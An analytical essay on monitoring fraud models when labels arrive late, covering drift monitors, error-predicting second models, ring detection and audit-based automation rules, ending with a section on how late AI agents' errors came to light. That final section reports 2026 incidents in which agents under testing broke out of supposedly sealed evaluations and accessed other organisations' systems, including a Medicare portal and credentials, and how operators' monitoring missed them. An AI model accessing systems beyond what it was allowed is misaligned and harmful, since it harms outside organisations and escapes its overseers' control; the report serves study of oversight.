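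*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) generalises this idea. It allows the fraud rate and a few features to change together and assumes that the rest of the relationship stays fixed. Its method, SEES, did poorly in later tests in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which changed a few features of the data and used a simple linear model. Two versions of SEES did worst when performance changed a lot. The newer paper's method scored 0.848 on its measure of detection power, against roughly 0.14 for the others. The 2022 paper suggests using a small number of new labels as the natural next step. Detecting a change that doesn't affect the features requires a labelled sample.

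### A test with injected drift

Solozobov tested a label-free monitor in April 2026 on 590,540 online payments from a public dataset covering 182 days. He trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. The monitor combined shifts in the scores and in 52 features with the model's uncertainty.

He then altered the data in three ways. For covariate drift, he added random noise to the payment amount and two other features. For mixed drift, he added noise and flipped between 3% and 30% of the labels. For concept drift, he left the features unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate in the last window was 0.2%.

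The monitor scores how far the available evidence can support decisions about the model, where 1 is best. Solozobov compared this score with a version calculated from the true labels.

| Drift | Windows detected | Monitor's score, last window | Score using labels, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Covariate | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Mixed | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
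| Concept, features unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The design guaranteed the result in the last row. The features were the same with and without the relabelling, so the monitor had to give the same score both times. The experiment clearly illustrates the limit, but it doesn't measure how often real fraud changes without changing the features. Solozobov suggests that attacks on payment systems typically alter both the features and their relation to fraud, in which case the results for mixed drift would matter more.

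The perfect results for covariate and mixed drift came from very large changes. Noise affected every payment in a window, and the feature PSI reached 12.9 to 15.1, more than 50 times the study's threshold of 0.25. Even the smallest amount of noise tested reduced the monitor's rating for features to zero. The gang's 500 purchases among a million would cause a shift of about a thousandth of the threshold, and the study did not test shifts that small.

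The definition of detection also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Solozobov counted a drift as detected if the monitor's score differed by more than 0.05 from its score on an unaltered copy of the same window. A company has no unaltered copy, so it would have to interpret the score without that comparison, and the score falls as labels age even if nothing else changes. In the first window, covariate drift lowered the score from 0.751 to 0.653. In the second window, the score without drift was 0.607, so a company could not tell from a score in the low 0.6s whether its payments had changed.

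That decline comes from the scoring scheme. The score is a weighted sum of four parts, multiplied by a penalty when labels or reliability fall too low:

- the share of decisions with labels (20%)
- the freshness of those labels (30%)
- the model's reliability (30%)
- how well past payments represent current ones (20%)

Solozobov chose these weights and says that other choices would give different results. A company can calculate the first two parts from its label dates, without a monitor. The delays were also simulated. The share of decisions with labels falls in equal steps from 88% to 40% over the five windows, and freshness shrinks by about 2% a day, regardless of how fraud changes. The study's suggestion that teams check true outcomes at least every 30 days depends on the chosen 2% rate.

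### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

A monitor can look for an increase in the kinds of payments its model tends to get wrong, rather than for any change in the payments. Mastercard's PRODEM, described in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), does this with a second model trained to predict the fraud model's errors. The second model can be larger and slower because no customer is waiting for its answer. It learns to imitate the fraud model's scores and to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong.

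When the second model classifies the fraud model's decision as probably wrong, the monitor counts a flagged payment as a false alarm and an approved payment as a missed fraud. It raises an alert if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its starting level, or if either the number of false alarms or their ratio to caught frauds exceeds 125% of its starting level.

Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on nine months of data from large card issuers. One dataset has more than three million transactions a month, with fraud in 0.42% of approved transactions. The other has about five million active accounts a month, 0.91% of them fraudulent. For each dataset, they trained the fraud model on months 1 and 2 and the second model on month 3. They tested on months 4 to 9, which are numbered 1 to 6 in the results.

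About two thirds of the errors that the second model predicted were real, and it found about two thirds of all errors. The best simple alternative used the fraud model's uncertainty (entropy) and reached about half. On both datasets, PRODEM raised its alarm in test month 4, the entropy method in month 5, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in month 6.

Month 6 is surprisingly late for a test that could detect tiny shifts in so many payments. The researchers applied it to the 20 most important features at the 1% level, but they do not explain how many features had to shift before they counted the model as failing. A stricter or looser rule could have changed the comparison. They also do not report how often PRODEM gives false alarms, so its early alarms are weak evidence that it is a good monitor. A system that gave an alarm every month would have raised the first alarm on both datasets.

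The estimated changes in performance from test month 1 to test month 6 better indicate how much the second model had learned.

| Measure | Transactions: actual | Transactions: estimated | Accounts: actual | Accounts: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Number of false alarms | +201% | +170% | +173% | +144% |

The estimates for false alarms are quite good. Both are somewhat low, but the team would have learned from each that false alarms had more than doubled. The estimates for fraud value are much worse. PRODEM underestimated the fall in fraud value on transactions and overestimated it on accounts, so a team with time to repair only one model would have picked the wrong one.

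Even these estimates may have had help from the true labels. The paper's formula for the share of fraud value caught is

Σ (amounts of flagged payments that the second model considers correct) / Σ (*amountᵢ* × *yᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is 1 if payment *i* was fraud. The denominator is the total value of actual fraud, which nobody knows until the labels arrive. A working monitor would have to estimate it, which would add error. This may be a slip in the notation, but if the researchers calculated the figures as printed, the results for fraud value did not come from a label-free method. The formula for the number of false alarms has no such problem.

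The second model also needs labels for its own training, and these might not have arrived by the time PRODEM gave its alarm in test month 4, which is month 7 of the data. The second model is trained on month 3's data, and Sethi and colleagues say that fraud labels take one to six months, so the slowest would arrive in month 9. By Ant International's figures, about 98% of fraud labels arrive within 120 days and roughly 94% within 90 days. A team that waited 120 days could have trained the second model only at about the end of month 7, while a team that waited 90 days could have trained it a month earlier. The paper doesn't describe withholding labels until the dates they would have arrived.

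By the end of month 7, most labels for the first test month would have arrived too, so the team could have measured that month's performance directly. It could also have estimated performance in later months from the labels that had arrived so far. The study compares PRODEM only with other label-free methods, so it does not show whether the second model would have given an earlier or more accurate warning than the labels already coming in.

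PRODEM has the same limit as the other monitors. It can detect trouble when customers start making more payments of a kind the fraud model already handled badly in month 3. If the gift-card purchases were harmless in month 3, the second model learned that approving them was correct, and it will keep treating those approvals as correct after the gang arrives.

### Looking at payments as a group

The gang's 500 purchases are hard to find among a million payments. If the gang makes all of them at one shop that normally sells 100 such cards a month, the jump in that shop's sales is easy to find, even though each purchase still looks ordinary.

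He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, used this idea at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company. They argue that a fraud ring can't grow large, keep its costs low and collect its money in many separate places at once. Fake customer accounts get cheaper in bulk, but each merchant account or bank card requires its own identity check, and the ring has to recruit each accomplice. A ring that wants to grow cheaply therefore sends payments from many accounts to a few merchants or drivers.

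The method starts with a weak signal, such as a tampered phone, that is common among fraudsters but also occurs among honest customers. For each merchant, it counts the transactions, *t*, and those with the signal, *s*. It then pulls the merchant's share towards the overall share *p*, so that a few odd transactions at a tiny shop do not trigger an alarm:

*p̃* = (*s* + *Mp*) / (*t* + *M*)

*M* is the average number of transactions per merchant. The merchant's score is its distance from the overall share, adjusted for size:

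*z* = (*p̃* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*t*)

Suppose 5% of all transactions come from tampered phones and the average merchant has 100 transactions. A merchant with 600 such transactions out of 1,000 scores about 73, while one with two out of two scores 0.1. He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40 because scores in quiet periods never exceeded about 30.

In their first case, fraudsters opened thousands of accounts and used promotional codes to pay for fake trips with drivers who were part of the scheme. The weak signal was that a trip used a promotion, and only about 16% of users with that signal were fraudsters. On one day at the height of the attack, the researchers flagged 3,650 users connected to drivers who scored at least 10. Of these users, 91% were known fraudsters, and the group included nearly all of the 3,337 known that day. At a threshold of 40, precision rose to 94%, but the method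 missed about 10% of the fraudsters.

The second case involved stolen credit cards. Fraudsters used them to top up balances on fake accounts, then spent the money at merchants in the ring. Signs of device tampering led to seven merchants and 466 users. Only 81 of the users were on the police list, an apparent precision of 17%. The researchers picked 20 of the other 385 at random and looked them up about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20, so they estimate that true precision was at least 87%. That estimate is somewhat uncertain because many of the bans came from later fraud cases, and those accounts may not have been fraudulent when the method flagged them. Only 56% of the known fraudsters showed the signal, so the method could not have found the rest.

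He and Loh say the method can detect an attack on the day it occurs. In their tests, they recalculated the scores once a day, and their summary of both cases gives a delay of one day. In the credit-card case, however, detections surged 10 to 14 days after the fraudulent top-ups did, because the pattern at the merchants appeared only when the fraudsters spent the money. The stolen cards' owners had already lost their money at the top-up. A delay of 10 to 14 days is still much shorter than the wait for most chargebacks.

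Most of this evidence comes from replaying past incidents. Grab switched the system on in December 2025, after the first attack had peaked and the company had suppressed it by pausing promotions. Other rules were running at the same time, so the later decline can't be credited to this method alone.

Grouping the transactions seems to have mattered more than the scoring formula in both incidents. When He and Loh ranked merchants and drivers by a plain count of weak signals, they got the same list as with the formula at the threshold of 40. The formula mattered more in a test with artificial attacks on a public network of product reviews, where 92% of the users it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 57% of those flagged by the count. The plain count tended to pick out large, honest sellers.

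The earlier limit still applies, but to a larger set of features. A monitor that looks at one payment at a time may be unable to tell the ring's payments from genuine ones. If the monitor also records where many accounts send their money, it can pick up a pattern that the ring cannot cheaply disguise. That pattern weakens if the ring can afford to spread its payments thinly across enough merchants, or if it mixes them with enough genuine ones.

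The method also finds attacks without measuring how well a fraud model is doing overall. A team could count how many of the flagged users' payments its model had approved, and a high count would be a useful warning that the model is missing organised fraud. The count would not show how many genuine customers the model refuses, and the method would miss a lone thief who makes one purchase with a stolen card, because there is no group to find.

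## What can delayed random audits prove about today's decisions?

Unlike these monitors, a random audit measures the error rate among the payments a fraud team's model approves, but its results also arrive late. If an audit shows that 1% of the payments approved in March were fraudulent, the team still has to decide in May whether to let the model keep approving such payments by itself.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision. The system may approve payments with low fraud scores and block those with high ones, while analysts review the rest. The company limits the error rate of each automatic action, for example to 2% fraud among approved payments and 5% genuine payments among blocked ones. The rule allows an automatic action only for scores where audits support it. The work is a single preprint with simulated audits and delays, but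 its mathematics makes clear what a team has to assume.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Deng first proves that past evidence alone can't guarantee today's error rate. Suppose it is 1 June, audit results take 60 days, and the system has approved 10,000 payments today. The team has the features and scores of every payment so far, but audit results only for payments made up to 2 April.

Today's 10,000 payments could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and the team's records would be the same either way, because nobody has learned the outcome of any payment made today. A rule based on those records must therefore make the same decision in both cases. If it allows automatic approval, the error rate is 0% when all the payments are genuine and 100% when all are fraudulent, so the rule can't guarantee any limit below 100%.

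The formal proof starts with any probability distribution *Q* for the team's records and extends it in two ways. The automated payments without labels have an error probability of 0 in one extension and 1 in the other. The records have the same distribution, *Q*, in both.

The argument works as well with error rates of 1% and 3%, on either side of a 2% limit, as it does with the unrealistic case in which every payment turns fraudulent overnight. It is also stronger than the argument about monitors that use only features, because it holds even if the team has years of audited outcomes.

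Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a team can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled payments only if the team's assumptions allow just one possible relation between features and outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that more unlabelled payments can't replace such assumptions.

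Every method therefore needs an assumption about change. Prati and de Faria fill in missing labels on the assumption that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Deng assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can rise.

### How the rule works

The company first fixes the model, the error limit *α*, the share of payments to audit, and up to 40 candidate thresholds for each action. It also chooses *L*, the fastest rise in the error rate that it will allow for, in percentage points per day or other period. The rule then has seven steps:

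1. Analysts audit payments chosen at random, each with the same probability.
2. The team uses only the audit results that have arrived.
3. For each candidate threshold, it takes the audits from a window chosen in advance and notes their number *n*, the number of errors *k* and the average age *g*.
4. It calculates an upper bound *U* on the past error rate and accepts the candidate only if *U* + *L* × *g* ≤ *α*.
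5. It uses the accepted thresholds that approve and block the most payments.
6. If the two ranges overlap, it turns off automatic blocking.
7. Analysts review all other payments, and audits of automated payments count towards their workload.

The bound *U* allows for luck in which payments the audit picked. It is the highest rate *p* for which

*n* × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] ≤ ln(1/*δ*)

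where *q* is the observed error rate *k*/*n*, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true past rate is above the bound. The expression in square brackets measures how poorly the observed rate fits a true rate of *p*.

Deng gives the full record for one day of a test on IEEE-CIS, the public dataset of online payments that Solozobov also used. The rule used 6,643 audits of payments with scores up to 0.0373. The audits were 15.2 days old on average, and 85 of them (1.28%) found fraud, which gave an upper bound of 1.906% on the fraud rate. With an assumed rise of zero, this was below the 2% limit, so the rule allowed automatic approval. The system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent, but a company could not have known that on the day.

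The bound was 0.094 percentage points below the limit. Dividing that by the average age of 15.2 days gives about 0.006 points a day, so the rule would have rejected this threshold if the company had allowed for a faster rise. Deng suggests reporting the highest daily rise that at least one candidate threshold could tolerate. Managers can then judge whether fraud could be rising faster than that, though the figure is no evidence that fraud is rising more slowly.

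The assumption is that today's error rate is at most *L* × *g* above the average in the audit window, whether it changed gradually or suddenly. Suppose a system misses 2,000 frauds in a million approved payments, an error rate of 0.2%, and a gang doubles that rate overnight. If the company allows for an increase of 0.005 percentage points a day and its evidence is 30 days old, the allowance is 0.15 percentage points. The actual increase is 0.2 percentage points, so the assumption is false.

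A correct guarantee can also hold during an attack, because it covers the average error rate over all approved payments. The 500 gift-card purchases in the earlier example add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate of a million payments. A company with an error rate of 0.2% and a limit of 0.5% would stay within its limit while the gang spent the money on its stolen cards.

The time an audit takes must also not depend on what it finds. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that delayed audits remain valid if, given what the team knew when it requested an audit, the delay is independent of the result. Suppose analysts audit 200 payments, clear 196 within a week and are still investigating the other four, which are frauds. The completed audits show no errors, although the true error rate in the sample is 2%. Deng avoids this problem by giving every audit in a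 test the same delay. A real team could avoid it by waiting until all the audits from a given day are complete before using any of the results.

The guarantee also depends on correct audit results. If analysts wait for cardholders to complain, and victims report only 85% of frauds, a recorded error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.35%. To audit blocked payments, the company would have to ask the customer or release some of the payments at random, as Stripe did.

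### How many audits the rule needs

The calculation is simplest when the audits find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent audits are all clean is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A team that wants 95% confidence needs this chance to be at most 5% at the highest rate it can accept. That rate is the limit *α* minus the allowance for stale evidence, *ρ* = *L* × *g*, so the number of audits must be at least

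*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (*α* − *ρ*))

| Error limit | Share of the limit used up by staleness | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 149 |
| 2% | Half | 299 |
| 2% | Three quarters | 598 |
| 2% | All | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | None | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 |

If evidence is 60 days old, an assumed rise of about 0.033 percentage points a day (2 ÷ 60) is enough to reach a 2% limit by itself, however many audits are done. Chargeback evidence is older still. If a company waits 120 days for chargebacks and uses a month of payments, the evidence is about 135 days old on average, and an assumed rise of about 0.015 percentage points a day, or less than half a point a month, is enough to reach the same limit.

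Errors in the sample increase the number of audits needed. If 1% of the audited payments are fraudulent, the team needs about 960 audits to meet a 2% limit under Deng's bound, even with no allowance for staleness.

These figures are for a single test, but the rule tests up to 80 thresholds every day, and an unsafe one may eventually pass by luck. Deng therefore divides the total error chance *δ* between all the tests. With *J* candidates for an action, each test on day *t* gets

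6*δ* / (*π*² × *t*² × 2*J*)

The factor 6/*π*² keeps the total within *δ* however long the rule runs, because the sum of 1/*t*² over all days is *π*²/6. With 40 candidates and a total of 5%, a 2% limit needs 390 clean audits on the first day instead of 149. By day 112, when the IEEE-CIS test ends, it needs 857.

### How far back to look

A longer window includes more audits, but they are older on average. If labels take *d* days and the window covers *W* days of payments, the average age is *d* + (*W* − 1)/2. The table is for a hypothetical company that audits ten approved payments a day, finds no errors, waits 30 days for labels, and allows for the error rate to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. The confidence level is 95% for a single test.

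| Window | Clean audits | Upper bound on past errors | Average age | Allowance for change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 150 | 1.98% | 37 days | 0.74% | 2.72% |
| 30 days | 300 | 0.99% | 44.5 days | 0.89% | 1.88% |
| 60 days | 600 | 0.50% | 59.5 days | 1.19% | 1.69% |
| 90 days | 900 | 0.33% | 74.5 days | 1.49% | 1.82% |
| 120 days | 1,200 | 0.25% | 89.5 days | 1.79% | 2.04% |

With a 2% limit, the company can approve payments automatically if it uses 30, 60 or 90 days of audits, but not 15 or 120. If its labels took 60 days instead of 30, every total would rise by 0.60 points and no window would meet the limit. The company could then get the total down to 1.59% by auditing 100 payments a day instead of 10 and using a ten-day window. This would work because the 60-day delay alone adds only 1.2 points, which is below the limit.

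The company must choose the window before it looks at the errors. Otherwise it could try several and keep the one whose sample happened to show the fewest errors.

The same trade-off arises in other changing environments. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) considers a true average that changes by at most Δ per period, with one new labelled case each period. The error from using the last *k* cases is then roughly (*k* − 1)Δ + 1/√*k*, and the best *k* is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). If the average changes eight times as fast, it is best to use a quarter as many cases. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) also splits the error into one part from drift and one from the limited number of cases.

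Han, Huang and Wang's method can choose a nearly optimal window without knowing Δ. It compares the average over a long window with the averages over shorter ones, and treats a difference too large to be due to chance as a sign of change. But it needs labels from the current period. With a 60-day delay, a team could tell on 1 June that fraud had risen between February and March, but not whether it had risen again in May.

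### Results on public datasets

Deng ran the main tests on three public datasets: IEEE-CIS, ULB (the card payments that Prati and de Faria also used) and Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions labelled as licit or illicit). Deng hid the existing labels and revealed a random share of them after a fixed delay, so no analyst checked any transactions. Deng repeated each test with ten different random draws. The tests are not an independent confirmation, because Deng had used these datasets earlier in the research.

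Certificate availability is Deng's measure of how often the evidence supported an automatic action. On ULB, with 10% of payments audited, it fell from 25.4% with no delay to 21.7% with a delay of one period, 12.1% with three and 2.9% with seven.

A period in ULB is an hour, so the last figure is for a seven-hour delay. Even this short delay probably mattered because the test lasted only 24 hours and the 0.1% limit was very strict. By Deng's formula, the rule needed about 7,700 clean audits in the first hour of the test and 14,000 in the last. Auditing 10% of payments supplied fewer than 600 an hour, so a seven-hour delay left about 4,000 audits unavailable. The result therefore shows the effect of having too few audits, not of fraud changing during the wait.

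The next table shows how the share of automated payments depended on the assumed rise in the error rate. The delay was three periods (days in IEEE-CIS, hours in ULB and the dataset's own time steps in Elliptic++). The limit for automatic approval was 2% in IEEE-CIS and Elliptic++ and 0.1% in ULB.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
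| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For IEEE-CIS, 2.5% of the limit is 0.05 percentage points a day. That modest assumption reduced automation from 84.4% to 5.4%, although staleness used up only 37% of the limit on average. The reason may be that some days had little room to spare. On the day described above, the upper bound was already 1.906%, so an allowance of even 0.1 points would have pushed it over the 2% limit, ruling out that threshold and forcing the system to approve fewer payments.

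Automation also varied with the random draw, especially on ULB. With no assumed rise, it ranged from about 33% to 96% between draws on ULB, compared with 81% to 88% on IEEE-CIS. A company makes only one draw, so on data like ULB it could end up at either end of the range.

The average error rates of automatically approved payments stayed below the limits, at 1.38% for IEEE-CIS, 0.013% for ULB and 1.93% for Elliptic++. These results assumed no rise, so they partly reflect how fraud happened to change in the data. The limits also apply to the number of frauds, not their value. On ULB, fraud's share of the approved money was 3.17 times its share of the approved payments.

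A similar rule with no allowance for change automated more payments than Deng's rule on all three datasets. The share of payments that analysts had to review was lower by 0.9 percentage points on IEEE-CIS, 7.2 on ULB and 1.7 on Elliptic++. This difference more likely comes from how the two rules calculate their bounds than from counting evidence age against the limit, which is Deng's explanation. The assumed rise was zero in this comparison, so age had no effect.

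### What the audits cost

Every audit of an automated payment uses some of the analyst time that automation was meant to save. On the day described above, analysts reviewed 490 payments and audited another 308, so they handled 24.4% of the day's payments even though the system had approved 85% automatically.

More audits can still reduce the total work if they allow the system to approve more payments. On IEEE-CIS with a three-day delay, Deng measured the total share of payments that analysts handled:

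| Share of payments audited | Total share handled by analysts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the rule had too little evidence, so more payments went to analysts. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. A company that audits 30% of its payments has to check at least that many, even if the system automates everything. But the best rate differed between datasets, and auditing 20% needed the least work on ULB and Elliptic++ with no delay.

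On ULB, analysts handled 46% of payments on average, but in the busiest 5% of hours across all draws they had to handle every payment because the rule allowed no automation. Deng counts reviews but does not model queues or shifts, so a real team might have trouble well before it had to handle every payment.

### When the assumed limit on change is wrong

If the error rate rises faster than the company assumed, it can exceed the limit. Deng proves that the excess is at most the difference between the actual and assumed daily increases, multiplied by the average age of the evidence. For example, if a company with a 2% limit allows for an increase of 0.01 percentage points a day, but the actual increase is 0.03 and the evidence is 45 days old on average, the error rate could be as high as 2.9%.

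Deng simulated this mistake for an action whose true error rate was 5% above the limit, such as 2.1% against a limit of 2%. The table gives the highest rate of wrong authorisation among the settings tested.

| Assumed change, as a share of true change | Unsafe action wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 60.59% |
| 100% | 4.06% |
| 150% | 0.045% |

In the worst setting, a company that ignored change would have allowed the unsafe action almost every time. Assuming too much change was safe, but the rule then allowed fewer safe actions. It allowed them 29.5% of the time on average when the company assumed the correct amount of change, and 1.2% of the time when the company assumed 50% more.

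Past data did not help in choosing the assumption. Deng used simulated audits from each dataset's development period to bound how much the error rate could have risen from one period to the next. For automatic approval, the median bounds were 8 to 16 times the error limit. On IEEE-CIS, that would allow a rise of about 16 percentage points in a day. Fraud had not risen nearly that fast, but there were too few audits per period to rule it out. If ten audits in a day find no errors, for instance, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 26%. The company would therefore have to set *L* by judgement, and the guarantee would depend on that judgement being sound.

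Deng ran a further test on BAF, a dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, with a delay of one month. Before examining individual applications, Deng specified that the rule should send all of them to an analyst if the assumed rise was 10% of the limit per month. The rule still automated 99.2% of them, and all ten draws failed the test.

The expected result, rather than the rule, seems to have been wrong. The evidence was about a month old, so the allowance used up only about a tenth of the limit. Only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, so the system could have approved every one and stayed within the 2% limit. Deng concludes that no single assumed rate works as a trigger for stopping automation in every case, because its effect depends on how old the evidence is and how far the audited error rate is below the limit.

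### Guarantees that hold only on average

A team doesn't have to assume a limit on change if it accepts a guarantee about the whole run instead of today's decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees that only a chosen share of a system's errors, say 10%, goes unaudited. The system audits every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks the others at random, for example with a probability of 5%. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because that error represents about 19 other errors that nobody checked. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

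This procedure is consistent with Deng's proof, even though it makes no assumption about how errors change, because it controls only an average over time. When a gang arrives, all its early purchases could go undetected except the few that spot checks find. The threshold then rises, and weeks of heavier auditing bring the average back to 10%, but the victims of the first weeks have already lost their money.

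The procedure also needs quick audits. Gibbs and colleagues assume that an audit is always right and corrects the decision, and that its result arrives before the next decision or batch. Their bound on the distance from the target grows with the size of the largest batch. If a company with a million payments a month treated each 60-day wait as one batch, the bound would be far above 100% and would guarantee nothing.

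*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies how delay affects forecasts that give a range of likely values. The forecaster widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a hit. If each outcome arrives *τ* steps late, the corrections split into *τ* separate sequences updated in rotation, much like the copies of a learning algorithm in the regret calculation. The long-run share of misses still approaches its target, but more slowly when the delay is longer. The paper's approximate bound for a forecast at a particular moment depends on how much the environment changed between the forecast and the outcome.

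They suggest comparing the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. A 60-day delay is short if a fraud pattern lasts two years, but long if a gang moves on after three weeks. In their simulations, the ratio of the two predicted performance well when each forecast error was correlated with the one before. It predicted performance less well when large errors came in bursts or the process switched between states, as fraud may do when a new gang arrives.

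## How late do the errors of AI agents come to light?

A company that takes card payments can use its long record of dated fraud reports to work out how old its evidence is. For AI agents, some of the errors with the best-documented dates come from a handful of incidents in 2026, in which agents being tested or trained gained access to other organisations' systems.

Each incident involves two delays. The discovery delay is the time from the agent's action until its operator (here, the company that developed and tested it) learns what the agent did. The disclosure delay is the time from that discovery until the operator tells the people affected, or the public.

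### The dated cases

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

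Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's agent acted on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister made the incident public on 24 September.

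Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. The earliest incidents it covers date to April. Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. It sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July, reached two of them, and published its account on 30 July. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

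Google's Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the security company Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the AI developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after a newspaper reported them. Meta also had an incident linked to Irregular's tests and commented on it in August, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

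Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

All dates in the table are from 2026, and a blank cell means that the date is unknown.

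| Case | Agent's action | Discovery by the operator | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | | 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
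| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July (by Hugging Face) |
| Meta | | Late July | | August |

Google and Anthropic say that they did inform the parties in their blank cells, but they give no dates.

The Medicare case took 98 days from action to publication, and Anthropic's earliest case took 91 to 120 days, depending on when in April it happened. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident within 55 days, but took at least another 29 to write to the agency, and the public heard two weeks after that. Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to discover its earliest incident, then sent notices within three days and published within six. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic most, while OpenAI could have saved a month by writing to the agency sooner.

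Google took roughly two to three months to discover the incidents, and the public learned of them another seven or eight weeks later. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company said it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. A disclosure delay can therefore reflect a company's policy rather than difficulty in establishing the facts.

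A notice may also go unread. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and staff first saw it during a routine check the next afternoon, about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the weakness nine days after the email.

Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar keys). Eighteen days later, it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology with a fuller account. That account, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from the Medicare portal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned that it is better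 to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If operators follow that advice, the first labels for agents' actions will arrive sooner, but operators will have to correct those labels more often.

### Why discovery took so long

Apart from Hugging Face, the affected organisations seem to have noticed nothing. The two that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity, and the Australian government has asked its investigators why its systems missed the agent. The operators hadn't noticed either. O'Neill and Ghaffary point out in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor its victims had noticed the intrusions.

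The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, so Google probably learned of Gemini's actions through the same search. Actions from January, April, May and June were all discovered within a few weeks of one another. If the attack had happened three months later, the operators might well have discovered the other incidents three months later too.

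These delays therefore can't serve as a maturation curve for agent errors. Cardholders find fraud at many different times, as each reads a statement, so the share found by day 30 is fairly stable from month to month. The agent incidents were found in one burst of searching, so their delays give little indication of how long the next error will stay hidden.

The evidence was also available much earlier than in card fraud, where the bank has to wait for the cardholder to object. Anthropic had a transcript of the agent's actions and much of its written reasoning from the day of each test run. It found the three incidents within two days of starting to look. The company says it could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

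A search of stored transcripts can still miss errors. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs, but this search left out a set of runs that also had internet access (Anthropic, 2026). Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They included the January incident, which was therefore discovered six to eight months after it happened.

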